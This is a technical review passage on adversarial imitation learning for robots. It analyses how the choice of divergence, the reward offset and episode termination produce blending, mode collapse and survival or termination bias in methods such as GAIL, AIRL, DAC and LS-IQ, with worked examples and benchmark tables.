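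The rest of the disagreement may come from the reward formula, since Ghasemipour and colleagues' version of GAIL uses log D, the reward for softened reverse KL. With Ke and colleagues' three actions, softened reverse KL is 0.13 for a single action and infinite for the mixed policy, because the mixed policy sometimes chooses c and the expert never does. Jensen–Shannon, which corresponds to Ho and Ermon's original reward, is lower for the mixed policy. Two versions of GAIL can therefore rank the same two policies in opposite orders. "More mode-seeking" seems to describe the log D version well, but not the original in general.

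Ghasemipour and colleagues suspected that mode-seeking divergences help when demonstrations are few, because the quality of each run matters more than variety. Their benchmark results did not settle this, and they called for tests with experts who behave in several ways.

### How optimisation can override the divergence

A divergence ranks policies, but training may not reach the best-ranked one because it relies on data that the current policy collects. Suppose the robot already steers to +3 with a spread of 0.5. Every action it tries has u = 1/2, because the experts take that lane half as often as the robot does. The reward for any f-divergence depends only on u, so every action the robot tries gets the same reward, and training gives the policy no signal to change. Forward KL would assign an enormous reward to the left lane, but that lane is 12 standard deviations away, so the robot will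 practically never sample it.

The estimated divergence is just as uninformative. The true forward KL of this policy is 35.3, but averaging u log u over the policy's own samples gives −0.35, and a divergence can't be negative. Ke and colleagues note in an appendix that an estimate based on the policy's samples leaves out the places the policy doesn't go. In their small environments, estimates for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often far below the true values for the policies that the estimates ranked best.

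Behavioural cloning, by contrast, takes both lanes into account from the start because it averages over the expert's data, so it would move the same robot to the middle. Minimising forward KL may therefore blend two behaviours when done by cloning but keep only one when done in the adversarial loop.

A policy trained with reverse KL can keep every expert behaviour if it is able to reproduce them all. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a reverse-KL version of their method to train a simulated point mass to match a target distribution of positions with several modes, and the trained policies followed complex trajectories that covered the modes. A policy that uses one Gaussian at each step can do this over many steps, because random noise may push it slightly to one side early on and later steps can then continue towards that side. When the policy makes only a single decision, as in the obstacle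 example, there are no later steps to build on the noise.

### What a policy loses by keeping one behaviour

The argument for settling on one behaviour is strongest when the agent has to carry out a single plan. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, a 2025 survey of methods that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead, applies this argument to robots that average over several sampled plans. According to the survey, such a planner usually commits to one option without intervention as the alternatives drop away, but this may take too long in a changing environment. Reverse KL makes it commit sooner, which can prevent dangerous hesitation.

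A policy that keeps only one behaviour can fail when circumstances rule that behaviour out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning* (2025) tested robots on tasks that demonstrators had solved in several ways. In one task, the arm was physically unable to use the second way in about half of the instances. A policy that had learned only that way would have failed in those instances, even though it copied a real expert faithfully. Datres and colleagues make the same point about robot arms that can reach one target with several joint positions, since an obstacle or a joint limit may block the only position the policy kept.

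Variety also helps methods that improve a policy after imitation. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list several in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, including sampling many candidate actions and picking the best, and continuing with reinforcement learning. Sampling doesn't help if all the candidates are the same grasp, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes tries. Arenz and Neumann, who build their own method on reverse KL, accept that its safer behaviour may be less varied than the expert's.

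*Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which more variety in the demonstrated trajectories helps imitation up to a point and then hinders it. Where the peak falls depends on the assumptions built into the learner.

One approach is to match the expert's variety, covering several modes if the expert did and settling on one if the expert did. Demonstrations can show that an expert sometimes went left and sometimes right, but not whether the variety served a purpose, such as avoiding a blocked lane, or was only habit. They also don't show what lies between the lanes. Copying the expert's variety is a sensible default for a policy that can represent both behaviours, but a single Gaussian fitted to cover both lanes hits the obstacle between them.

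### Do more expressive policies remove the problem?

If the policy could be a mixture of two Gaussians, it could match the experts exactly, so the choice of divergence would not matter. Many robot policies now use diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an action in several small steps and can in principle represent almost any distribution. Flow models still do some averaging. *MARS Policy* (2026) explains that training averages the direction in which the model should move the sample at each point, and that the model's ability to produce different actions comes from the random starting noise.

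Datres and colleagues prove a limit on this ability. A continuous function that turns some noise values into "left" and others into "right" has to pass through everything in between, so it must either change very steeply or produce some actions in the gap. In the obstacle example, with noise from a standard bell curve, a straight line of slope 3.04 reproduces the forward-KL policy and its 26% of actions near the obstacle. If the function splits its actions evenly between the lanes and its slope never exceeds 10, at least 8% land near the obstacle. Getting that share below 1% takes a slope of about 80. Training methods that keep a network smooth can therefore bring blending back, or leave some modes with very little probability.

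Datres and colleagues also study policies that first choose a hidden code and then compute the action from it. To preserve two equally common lanes, the code must carry one bit about which lane the expert took. A common training penalty limits this information, and the limit is inversely proportional to the penalty's weight. With a heavy enough penalty, the code no longer records the lane. Their tests on simulated navigation and a physical robot with two valid behaviours supported both mechanisms.

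Even a policy that can represent several behaviours may never be trained on more than one for the same situation. Demonstrations normally record one action for each situation, and with camera images no situation repeats exactly. Chew Chia and colleagues point out that such data are equally consistent with an expert who varies their action in a given situation and one who always takes the same action there but changes it abruptly from one situation to the next. Diffusion models trained on little data tend to learn the second kind of behaviour because they memorise the recorded action.

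To isolate this effect, they built a task with four valid ranges for one action coordinate and trained diffusion policies on 1,000 recorded actions each. One policy's data had a single action from each of 1,000 situations, while another's had 100 actions from each of 10 situations. In situations from its training data, the first policy put all its valid actions in one range, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped it find the others. The second policy spread its actions evenly over all four. Both put a similar share of their actions outside the valid ranges. With 100,000 recorded actions, a policy trained on one action per situation did as well as the others, so the problem is limited to sparse data. They then tried this on a simulated truck-unloading task by asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. In one example, ten samples from the resulting policy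 reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from an ordinary policy all chose the same one.

These policies kept one behaviour per situation because the demonstrations recorded only one action for each. Lost variety is usually attributed to reverse KL or a similar objective, but these policies were trained without any mode-seeking divergence.

Other recent results suggest that common benchmarks would reveal little of this. Datres and colleagues found limited evidence of several valid actions per situation in standard robot simulations, where plain regression remained competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared diffusion and flow policies on common cloning benchmarks and concluded that their success does not come from capturing several modes. It attributed their success to computing the action in several supervised steps, with a suitable amount of noise in training. A two-step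 regression policy built this way performed about as well as flow policies. On three real robot tasks, *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) found that an ordinary diffusion policy matched the expert's number of modes less closely than the paper's own method did. That measure counts clusters of actions but doesn't show whether those actions would work.

All this evidence on diffusion and flow policies comes from supervised training on recorded or newly requested expert actions. In the adversarial loop, an expressive policy would still get no reward for the second lane until it happened to try it. A robot whose actions all start in one lane would stay there, even if its network could represent more.

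## Why do some learned rewards make an agent stall and others make it quit?

The robot at the obstacle stays parked at the goal once it arrives, so all its runs have the same length. Many other tasks end when the agent succeeds, falls over or breaks something, and the agent's own behaviour then decides how many rewards it collects. If every step earns a positive reward, the agent has a reason to stall, whatever the demonstrations show. If every step earns a negative reward, it has a reason to quit. These two pressures are survival bias and termination bias. (*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls the second one "penalty bias".)

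### Return is length times average reward

For any policy, the expected undiscounted return equals the expected number of steps, L, times the average reward per step, r̄. Only r̄ has anything to do with the divergence. The assumptions that Ghasemipour and colleagues make about episode length keep L constant. If L can vary, a small change in the policy changes the return by

L Δr̄ + r̄ ΔL.

With the reward r(u) = u f′(u) − f(u) held fixed, Δr̄ equals minus the change in the divergence, so the term L Δr̄ rewards better imitation. The term r̄ ΔL rewards longer episodes when the average reward is positive and shorter ones when it is negative, whether or not imitation improves. With a discount, the formula stays the same, except that a step t steps ahead adds γ^t to L instead of 1, so L can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

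The length term can easily be the larger one. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the average reward is 0.69. One extra step then adds 0.69 to the return, so the agent gains unless the divergence rises by more than 0.0069.

Adding a constant c to the reward r̄ leaves Δr̄ unchanged, so the constant affects the agent only through the length of its episodes. Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons of behaviour have met the same problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but can change them if episodes may end at different times. In the preference model it analyses, the constant does not affect which of two segments a person is likely to prefer, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences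 and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that such an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable, and suggests that this may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length.

### The divergence leaves the constant open

The divergence doesn't determine the constant either, because adding c(u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged but shifts the reward by c at every step. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) notes this freedom in the choice of f, and *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) contains a recent proof. The table shows two generators for each of four divergences, with the reward each produces. The last column gives the reward per step for an agent that matches the expert perfectly (u = 1 everywhere).

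| Divergence | Generator | Reward | Per step at a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | u | 1 |
| Forward KL | u log u − u + 1 | u − 1 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | log u − 1 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | −log u + u − 1 | log u | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | log(1 + u) − log 2 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | the same, plus (u − 1) log 2 | log(1 + u) | 0.69 |
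| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | u² − 1 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | u² − 1 | u² + 1 | 2 |

Sason and Verdú list both generators for forward KL and both for chi-squared as equally good definitions. They are equally good for measuring a distance, but the reward u² + 1 gives the agent at least 1 for every step it survives, and u² − 1 does not. For reverse KL, f-MAX derives one reward and AIRL uses another. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat these two as equivalent, which is right under their assumptions about episode length. But in a task where a perfect imitator runs for 1,000 steps, it would receive a total reward of −1,000 under one formula and 0 under the other.

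Survival and termination bias therefore come from the offset, which the designer has to choose separately from the divergence. For every divergence, and at every point in training, setting the offset to c = −r̄ removes the length term and with it the pressure to stall or quit. A small policy step that raises the return then lowers the divergence. But this offset changes as the policy does, so no single constant works throughout training.

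The divergence limits how far adding or subtracting a constant can change the reward's sign. The Jensen–Shannon reward log(1 + u) has no upper bound, so subtracting a constant can't make it negative everywhere. Similarly, log D has no lower bound, so adding a constant can't make it positive everywhere. The reverse-KL reward is unbounded in both directions, so no constant can give it a single sign. Clipping the discriminator's output removes these restrictions. With log u clipped to between −10 and 10, as in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, adding 10 removes every negative reward and subtracting 10 removes every positive one.

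People still set the offset by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a large robot policy on a reward computed from a cloned policy. The reward is high when an action is much more likely under the cloned policy than under random choice. It is positive for correct actions in familiar states, so in tasks that end on success it would encourage the robot to "stay alive" and never finish. The paper therefore subtracts the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clips the result, which makes every reward negative. Its method uses no discriminator, so the problem isn't specific to adversarial training. The fix relies on knowing that the tasks end on success. If the robot could also end an episode by dropping the object, a negative reward at every step would give it a reason to do so.

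Adding a constant c to the reward at every step makes an endless future worth c/(1 − γ) more. This would leave every comparison unchanged if the end of an episode were also worth c/(1 − γ) more, which is 69.3 for c = log 2 and γ = 0.99. Standard programs value everything after the end at zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this undervalues ending when all rewards are positive and overvalues it when all are negative. *LS-IQ* (2023) makes a similar point about methods that learn the agent's long-run values directly. Both *LS-IQ* and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) propose learning the value of the end.

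### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task with three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the midpoint. From there it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. A rival policy returns to the start once before going to the goal, so it takes four steps.

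Suppose the discriminator has trained to convergence on these two policies. Half of the expert's steps go from start to midpoint, and so do half of the rival's, so u = 1 and D = 1/2. Finishing makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the rival's, which gives u = 2 and D = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so there u and D are zero. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 for moving to the midpoint, 0 for going back and 1.10 for finishing. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The base rescales all the rewards together and doesn't affect which policy wins.)

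With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The looping policy collects the midpoint reward twice and gets a return of 2.44. The expert's return is higher only if the midpoint reward is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for finishing. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 0.022, far below the actual midpoint reward of 0.69. With these rewards, γ would have to be below about 0.73, where the agent barely values a reward ten steps away. Most reinforcement learning uses a γ much closer to 1.

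The next table repeats the calculation at γ = 0.99 for the same two policies with other rewards. Going back has D = 0, which would make log D and log u equal −∞, so log u is clipped at −10.

| Reward | To midpoint | Back | Finish | Expert's return | Loop's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| −log(1 − D) − log 2 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
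| log D | −0.69 | −10.00 | −0.41 | −1.09 | −11.67 |
| log D − log(1 − D) (AIRL) | 0.00 | −10.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −9.23 |

Subtracting log 2 makes the expert win at every discount factor below 1. The first two rows are both for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which confirms in this case that the stalling comes from the offset.

The example compares only two policies on one fixed reward. The best policy on that reward is to loop forever, which is worth 34.8. But in the adversarial loop the discriminator retrains, and the reward for finishing rises as the agent finishes less often. If the agent goes back N times per episode on average, finishing has u = N + 1 and earns log(N + 2), while the other two rewards stay the same. The agent becomes indifferent between finishing and going back when log(N + 2) reaches the value of looping from the midpoint, γ log 2/(1 − γ²). This takes about 25 loops for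 γ = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ for γ = 0.99. In the second case, if log u is clipped at 10, the reward for finishing never gets high enough, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.35, half its maximum. So even a perfect discriminator and unlimited retraining don't recover the expert's policy here.

An agent that starts with the expert's policy also has no reason to keep it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an "oracle" discriminator that gives a reward R whenever the agent takes the expert's action, and 0 otherwise. Their agent follows the expert up to the last step, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one so that the episode never ends. At that point, finishing would earn R, while alternating earns 0, then R, then 0, and so on, for a discounted total of Rγ/(1 − γ²). Alternating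 earns more whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, however long the expert's path is.

The three-state task gives the same threshold. If the agent already matches the expert, D is 1/2 for both of the expert's moves, so each gets a reward of log 2, and going back gets 0. These are the oracle's rewards with R = log 2. Kostrikov and colleagues' threshold is higher, at 0.73, only because their discriminator was trained on an agent that already loops, so it gives a higher reward for finishing.

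### When quitting is cheaper than imitating

In the three-state task, log D also favours the expert, although it is negative at every step. Only reaching the goal stops the negative rewards, so an agent that tries to end the episode heads for the goal, as the expert does. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that log D can produce good results in such tasks without any expert trajectories.

Suppose instead that the expert is a one-legged robot that hops forever, and that the agent can also fall, which ends the episode. When the agent matches the expert perfectly, D = 1/2 on every hop, so the reward log D is −0.69 per hop. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever gives a discounted return of −69.3. The expert never falls, but if log D is clipped at −10, falling gives a single reward of −10. An agent that imitates perfectly can therefore improve its return by falling immediately, and this holds for every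 γ above about 0.93. A perfect discriminator without clipping would prevent this by giving falling an infinite penalty. Adding log 2 to log D also prevents it, because each hop then gets a reward of 0 while falling still gets −9.3.

A survival bonus happens to suit this task. Under −log(1 − D), the agent earns 0.69 for each hop and nothing for a fall, so it keeps hopping. Each of the two one-signed rewards therefore works in one type of task and fails in the other. Jena and colleagues add a harder type, in which the agent should finish a job quickly but can also end the episode by failing, such as by breaking the glass it was supposed to pick up. An always-positive reward gives the agent a reason to delay finishing the job, and an always-negative reward gives it a reason to break the glass if that ends the episode sooner.

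The offset that makes the reward zero at u = 1 creates no such preference at a match. Everything the expert does then earns zero, and everything it never does earns less, so no policy can have a positive return and the expert's return is exactly zero. This holds for every smooth f-divergence in the table, every discount factor and every rule for ending episodes. However, behaviour made up only of steps the expert sometimes takes also earns zero, so an agent whose expert occasionally circles could circle forever without penalty. Also, at an exact match the agent's data contain no examples of wrong behaviour, so the discriminator may no longer detect it.

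### The pressure before the agent matches the expert

Earlier in training, the average reward r̄ also determines the pressure to end the episode. The AIRL reward is log u, and with an optimal discriminator its average over the policy's own data is Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E / ρ_π), which is minus the reverse KL divergence. Single steps can earn positive rewards, but the average is negative until the agent matches the expert, when it reaches zero. The pressure to end the episode is therefore stronger when the agent imitates the expert less closely.

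This fits what Kostrikov and colleagues describe. They attribute the problem to the policy being untrained at the start. The discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert at that stage, so most of the agent's steps earn negative rewards, and agents commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating. The average shows that the pressure to end early weakens as the agent improves but doesn't reverse.

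With −log(1 − D), the agent's incentive to prolong its episodes instead grows as its imitation improves. The average reward is log 2 minus the KL divergence from the policy to the equal mixture of policy and expert. That divergence lies between 0 and log 2, so the average reward does too, and it reaches log 2 only when the policy matches the expert. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, a perfect imitator therefore collects a total reward of about 693. With log D, the average reward is at most −log 2, which it reaches when the policy matches the expert, so the agent receives a penalty of at least 0.69 per step on average throughout training.

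With the offset that makes the reward zero at a match, the divergence itself decides which way the agent leans during training. Because u averages 1 for a policy that covers everything the expert does, Jensen's inequality implies that a reward that flattens out as u grows has a negative average, and one that gets steeper has a positive average:

- log u averages minus the reverse KL divergence;
- log(1 + u) − log 2 averages between −0.69 and 0;
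- u − 1, for forward KL, averages exactly 0;
- u² − 1 averages the chi-squared divergence itself, which is positive until the match.

Both the offset and the shape of the reward matter until the agent matches the expert, after which any remaining bias comes from the offset. In tasks of variable length, the constant average for forward KL is an advantage because u − 1 doesn't push episodes to be longer or shorter. The positive average for chi-squared is less reliable than it looks, since it may come from a few very large rewards that a small sample misses.

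### Are rewards with both signs unbiased?

If one-signed rewards cause the trouble, a reward that can take either sign is the obvious remedy. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) uses log D − log(1 − D) for this reason. Jena and colleagues, who call such rewards "neutral", later made the fullest case for it. Their argument again uses an oracle discriminator. The reward is now R for the expert's action and −R for any other, because replacing D with 1 − D flips the formula's sign.

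If an expert path has p steps, an agent that copies all but the last step and then alternates between wrong and right actions earns −R, +R, −R and so on from that point. With discounting, this adds up to −R/(1 + γ), so looping earns less than the +R for finishing for every γ. An agent that ends the episode early must take at least one wrong action. At best it copies p − 1 steps and then earns −R where the expert earns +R, so quitting also earns less than finishing. Jena and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward overcomes both biases.

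However, the oracle is a poor model of a discriminator that keeps retraining. The oracle gives the expert's action a reward of R no matter how often the agent already takes it. Once the agent matches the expert, an optimal discriminator gives that action D = 1/2 rather than a value near 1. This is the centre of the formula's symmetry, where the reward is zero, so the expert's path has a return of 0 instead of a large positive one. That is still better than looping or quitting, which both include heavily penalised actions, so Jena and colleagues' conclusion holds when the agent matches the expert. But the agent doesn't get the steady positive reward that, in their account, keeps it from quitting.

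The difference is much larger before the agent matches the expert. Suppose the expert always takes the same action, and the agent takes it with probability q and otherwise takes an action the expert never takes, which leaves the state unchanged. The table shows the average reward per step for the oracle with R = 1 and for an optimal discriminator with log u clipped at −10.

| q | Oracle | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) − log 2 | −log(1 − D) | log D |
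|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | −8.77 | −0.453 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −4.65 | −0.144 | 0.55 | −5.20 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −0.91 | −0.021 | 0.67 | −1.58 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −0.09 | −0.002 | 0.69 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Even the oracle's average reward is negative for an agent that copies the expert less than half the time, so such an agent would lose less by stopping early. The argument compares finished trajectories and doesn't cover agents that are still learning to produce them. With the optimal discriminator, the neutral reward has a negative average at every q below 1. If the agent can end the episode with a single wrong action that has a reward of −10, then at q = 90% it loses less by quitting than by continuing unchanged when more than 11 steps remain. At q = 99%, the threshold is 111 steps.

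The agent can do better by copying the expert more often. On the fixed reward, each expert action earns a positive reward of log(1/q), so always copying beats quitting for any number of remaining steps. Jena and colleagues are therefore right about the best response to the neutral reward. Whether the agent finds that response depends on how hard the expert's behaviour is to learn. A robot may need millions of steps to learn to walk, but it can fall over from the start, and falling earns it a higher total reward until it can walk.

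The Jensen–Shannon reward with log 2 subtracted is milder than AIRL's neutral reward in this example. It also takes both signs, but its average never falls below −0.69 per step, whereas AIRL's can fall to almost −10. Its penalty for quitting is smaller too, at 0.69 instead of 10, but at q = 90%, quitting still loses less reward than continuing only when more than about 34 steps remain, compared with 11 for AIRL. A reward that takes both signs can therefore still be biased, because the pressure on episode length depends on the average reward, not its range.

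## How much apparent imitation is only episode length, and what removes the effect?

An agent with survival bias will do well on a task that rewards long episodes, and one with termination bias will do well on a task that ends on success, even if the agent has learned nothing from the expert. To find out how much of a score comes from these biases, researchers have trained agents with the usual reward formula but without demonstrations.

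### Training without demonstrations

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state-action pair. The reward, −log(1 − D), was therefore 0.69 per step whatever the agent did. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. The standard Hopper task gives one point for every step the robot stays upright, adds more for moving forward, and stops after 1,000 steps. A robot that only stood still would score about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little besides balancing. Its win over cloning is less impressive than it seems, because the cloned policy learned from only every twentieth step of the expert's runs. With complete runs, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

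Jena and colleagues ran a broader test in 2020 on five small gridworld tasks. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key and unlock a door first. Apart from the time limit, these two tasks end only on success. The other three can also end in failure:

- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens.
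- In DistShift, the agent crosses a room with lava in it, and touching either the lava or the goal ends the episode.

Each agent had 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes over three random seeds, with 20 test episodes each. DAC (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) is Kostrikov and colleagues' method, which adds an absorbing state after each episode.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
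|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69, no demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The difference between the log D row and the constant −0.69 row roughly measures what the demonstrations contributed. In Empty they contributed nothing, because an agent trying to end the episode has to find the goal anyway. They account for 20 of the 85 percentage points in DistShift, 75 of 100 in DoorKey, and the whole score in RedBlueDoors. The paper's text gives 25% for GoToDoor without demonstrations, but its table gives 38%. An agent that opens the nearest door would find the red one about a quarter of the time.

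Agents trained with the always-positive reward failed almost completely, with or without a trained discriminator, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. A thousand demonstrations did not overcome the survival bias.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that isolate the effect. Both have three states and last at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states or step into the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every state has a reward of +1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm− every state has a reward of −1, so it should stop as soon as it can. The agents trained for 500,000 steps and were given 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations. Each result covers 15 seeds.

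Freire and colleagues tested three published implementations of GAIL with mostly default settings. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A reward of −log(1 − D) in the first two and log D in the third would produce this pattern. Too little data can't explain it, because the task was simple and there were many demonstrations. Any of these implementations, used as a baseline, could therefore make GAIL look excellent or useless, depending on the task.

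### Why one software library rejects episodes of variable length

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods, warns against tasks with variable-length episodes. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on them. It doesn't apply this check to behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and so can't exploit episode length.

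Their main objection is that the rule for ending an episode was designed with the task in mind. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it ends when the car reaches the top of the hill. A method can solve either task by learning only whether the reward per step is positive or negative. Success is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on a real task without such a helpful rule.

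The developers think correcting the reward bias doesn't solve this problem, because it only lets every algorithm exploit the same information equally well. They recommend evaluating on fixed-length episodes, and maintain versions of common simulated tasks that continue after the robot falls. They allow exceptions for studies of the bias itself, for software tests, and for tasks where the ending is trivial compared with the behaviour, such as a robot having to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. In the last case, they want researchers to disclose the extra information prominently.

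*imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) reports benchmarks on these fixed-length versions, with five seeds each. On Hopper, GAIL scored 2,671, against 2,631 for the expert and −60 for a random policy. On Walker, a two-legged robot, it scored 2,643 against the expert's 2,673. GAIL can therefore learn these behaviours without early endings, and the no-demonstration result on Hopper doesn't mean that it learns only to survive. AIRL matched the expert on Hopper but scored only 722 on Walker, and on the four-legged Ant it scored −110 against the expert's 2,408. Episode length can't explain these failures, because all episodes were equally long.

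### Adding a state after the end

Many tasks have to end early, for example because a real robot would break if it carried on. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy for such tasks extends every episode on paper instead of in the environment:

1. Add one extra number, the indicator, to the description of every state. It is 0 during the episode.
2. When an episode ends in success or failure, add a step into an absorbing state, where the indicator is 1 and all other numbers are 0, and a step from that state to itself. Do this for both the expert's and the agent's runs, but not for runs that merely reach the time limit.
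3. Train the discriminator on these steps together with the ordinary ones, so that the absorbing state gets a learned reward r_A.
4. Value the last real step at r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_A/(1 − γ), where the second term is the sum of all rewards after the end. Standard programs count only the first term.

In practice they trained the value function to estimate the infinite sum through repeated one-step updates. Computing the sum directly from the formula was much less stable, perhaps because r_A changes whenever the discriminator does.

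After this change, every run that ends continues forever in the absorbing state, so every policy has discounted length L = 1/(1 − γ). The length term r̄ ΔL is then zero, and adding a constant to all rewards, including r_A, no longer changes the ranking of policies. This holds throughout training and for any divergence.

Adding an absorbing state removes the loop's advantage over the expert in the three-state task. With γ = 0.99 and the discriminator trained on discounted occupancies that include the absorbing state, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.41 for moving to the midpoint, 0 for going back, and 0.70 for finishing and for each step after the end. The expert's return is 70.0, compared with 69.0 for looping once and 20.5 for looping forever, which was the best policy without the absorbing state. The reward is still never negative, but the agent now continues to receive it after finishing.

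The remedy also corrects termination bias. Under log D, the robot that should hop forever gained by falling because it received the penalty of 10 only once. Its expert never enters the absorbing state, so a robot that falls now receives the same penalty at every later step too, for a total of 1,000.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC soon learned to imitate the demonstrations. However, the comparison may have changed the reward as well as the treatment of the absorbing state, because the paper's appendix lists DAC with the reward log D − log(1 − D). The researchers also compared AIRL with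 and without learned rewards for the absorbing state, since a reward that can be positive or negative can still make an agent end its episodes early.

### When episodes can end in several ways

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state is used for both success and failure, so a robot that picks up a glass ends up in the same state as one that breaks it. If much of the return comes from that state, the agent may learn to end the episode after about the right number of steps, whether or not it succeeds.

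The absorbing state dominates the occupancy measure in short tasks. If the expert finishes after ten steps and γ = 0.99, the absorbing state accounts for γ¹⁰, or about 90%, of the expert's occupancy. An agent that does something completely different for ten steps and then fails still shares this 90% with the expert. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert is only 0.066, less than a tenth of the maximum. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the task.

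The discriminator still receives the last real step, which answers this objection. Suppose the agent in GoToDoor picks each door a quarter of the time, always after the same number of steps as the expert. Opening the red door then has u = 4 and a reward of log 5, or 1.61, while opening a wrong door has u = 0 and a reward of 0. The rewards after the episode ends are the same in both cases, so they cancel, and the red door is the better choice.

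This reply seems right about the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy. In this example, the rewards after the episode ends add up to 68.6, so the agent has to detect a difference of 1.61 between two returns of around 70. The value function is a partly trained network, so its estimation error may hide the difference.

The experiments fit that explanation but don't confirm it. DAC succeeded in 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about what picking a door at random would give. But it reached only 83% in DoorKey, where success is the only way to end the episode early, so confusion between endings can't explain that shortfall. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC, which learns only from the current policy's data, whereas the original reuses older data. Their version learned more slowly than GAIL, and they suspect the absorbing state's reward was unstable.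 Some of DAC's low scores may therefore come from the reimplementation.

The paper's recommended reward, the two-signed log D − log(1 − D), did best or tied for best in all five tasks. Its margin over log D is small in two of the three tasks with several endings. Even if all 60 test episodes per task were independent, only the gap in DistShift would exceed two standard errors, and episodes from the same seed are not independent. In all five tasks, the agent should finish quickly, so the two-signed reward's early pressure to end the episode helps at least partly. None of the five tests whether the reward would make an agent quit a task in which it should survive.

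One could use several absorbing states, one for each type of ending. The discriminator could then learn which ending the expert reaches, and the difference between success and failure would count at every later step instead of once. But the program would need information about which rule ended the episode, and Jena and colleagues point out that users can't always modify the environment even to add a single state.

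### The same bias without a discriminator

Some newer methods skip the discriminator and learn the value function directly. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the average of Q over the policy's actions, ignoring an entropy bonus. Any choice of Q implies a reward for each step, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) adjusts Q so that this implied reward is high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's, then derives the policy from Q.

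*LS-IQ* identifies the same bias in IQ-Learn, which sets V to zero after the end of an episode. Its own method starts from a penalty on the squared reward, averaged equally over the expert's and the agent's data. With the settings used in the paper's test on absorbing states, training then pulls the implied reward towards +2 on the expert's steps and −2 on the agent's. A pair that occurs in both sets of data settles at the weighted average,

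r = 2(u − 1)/(u + 1),

which is zero at u = 1 and never leaves the range from −2 to 2.

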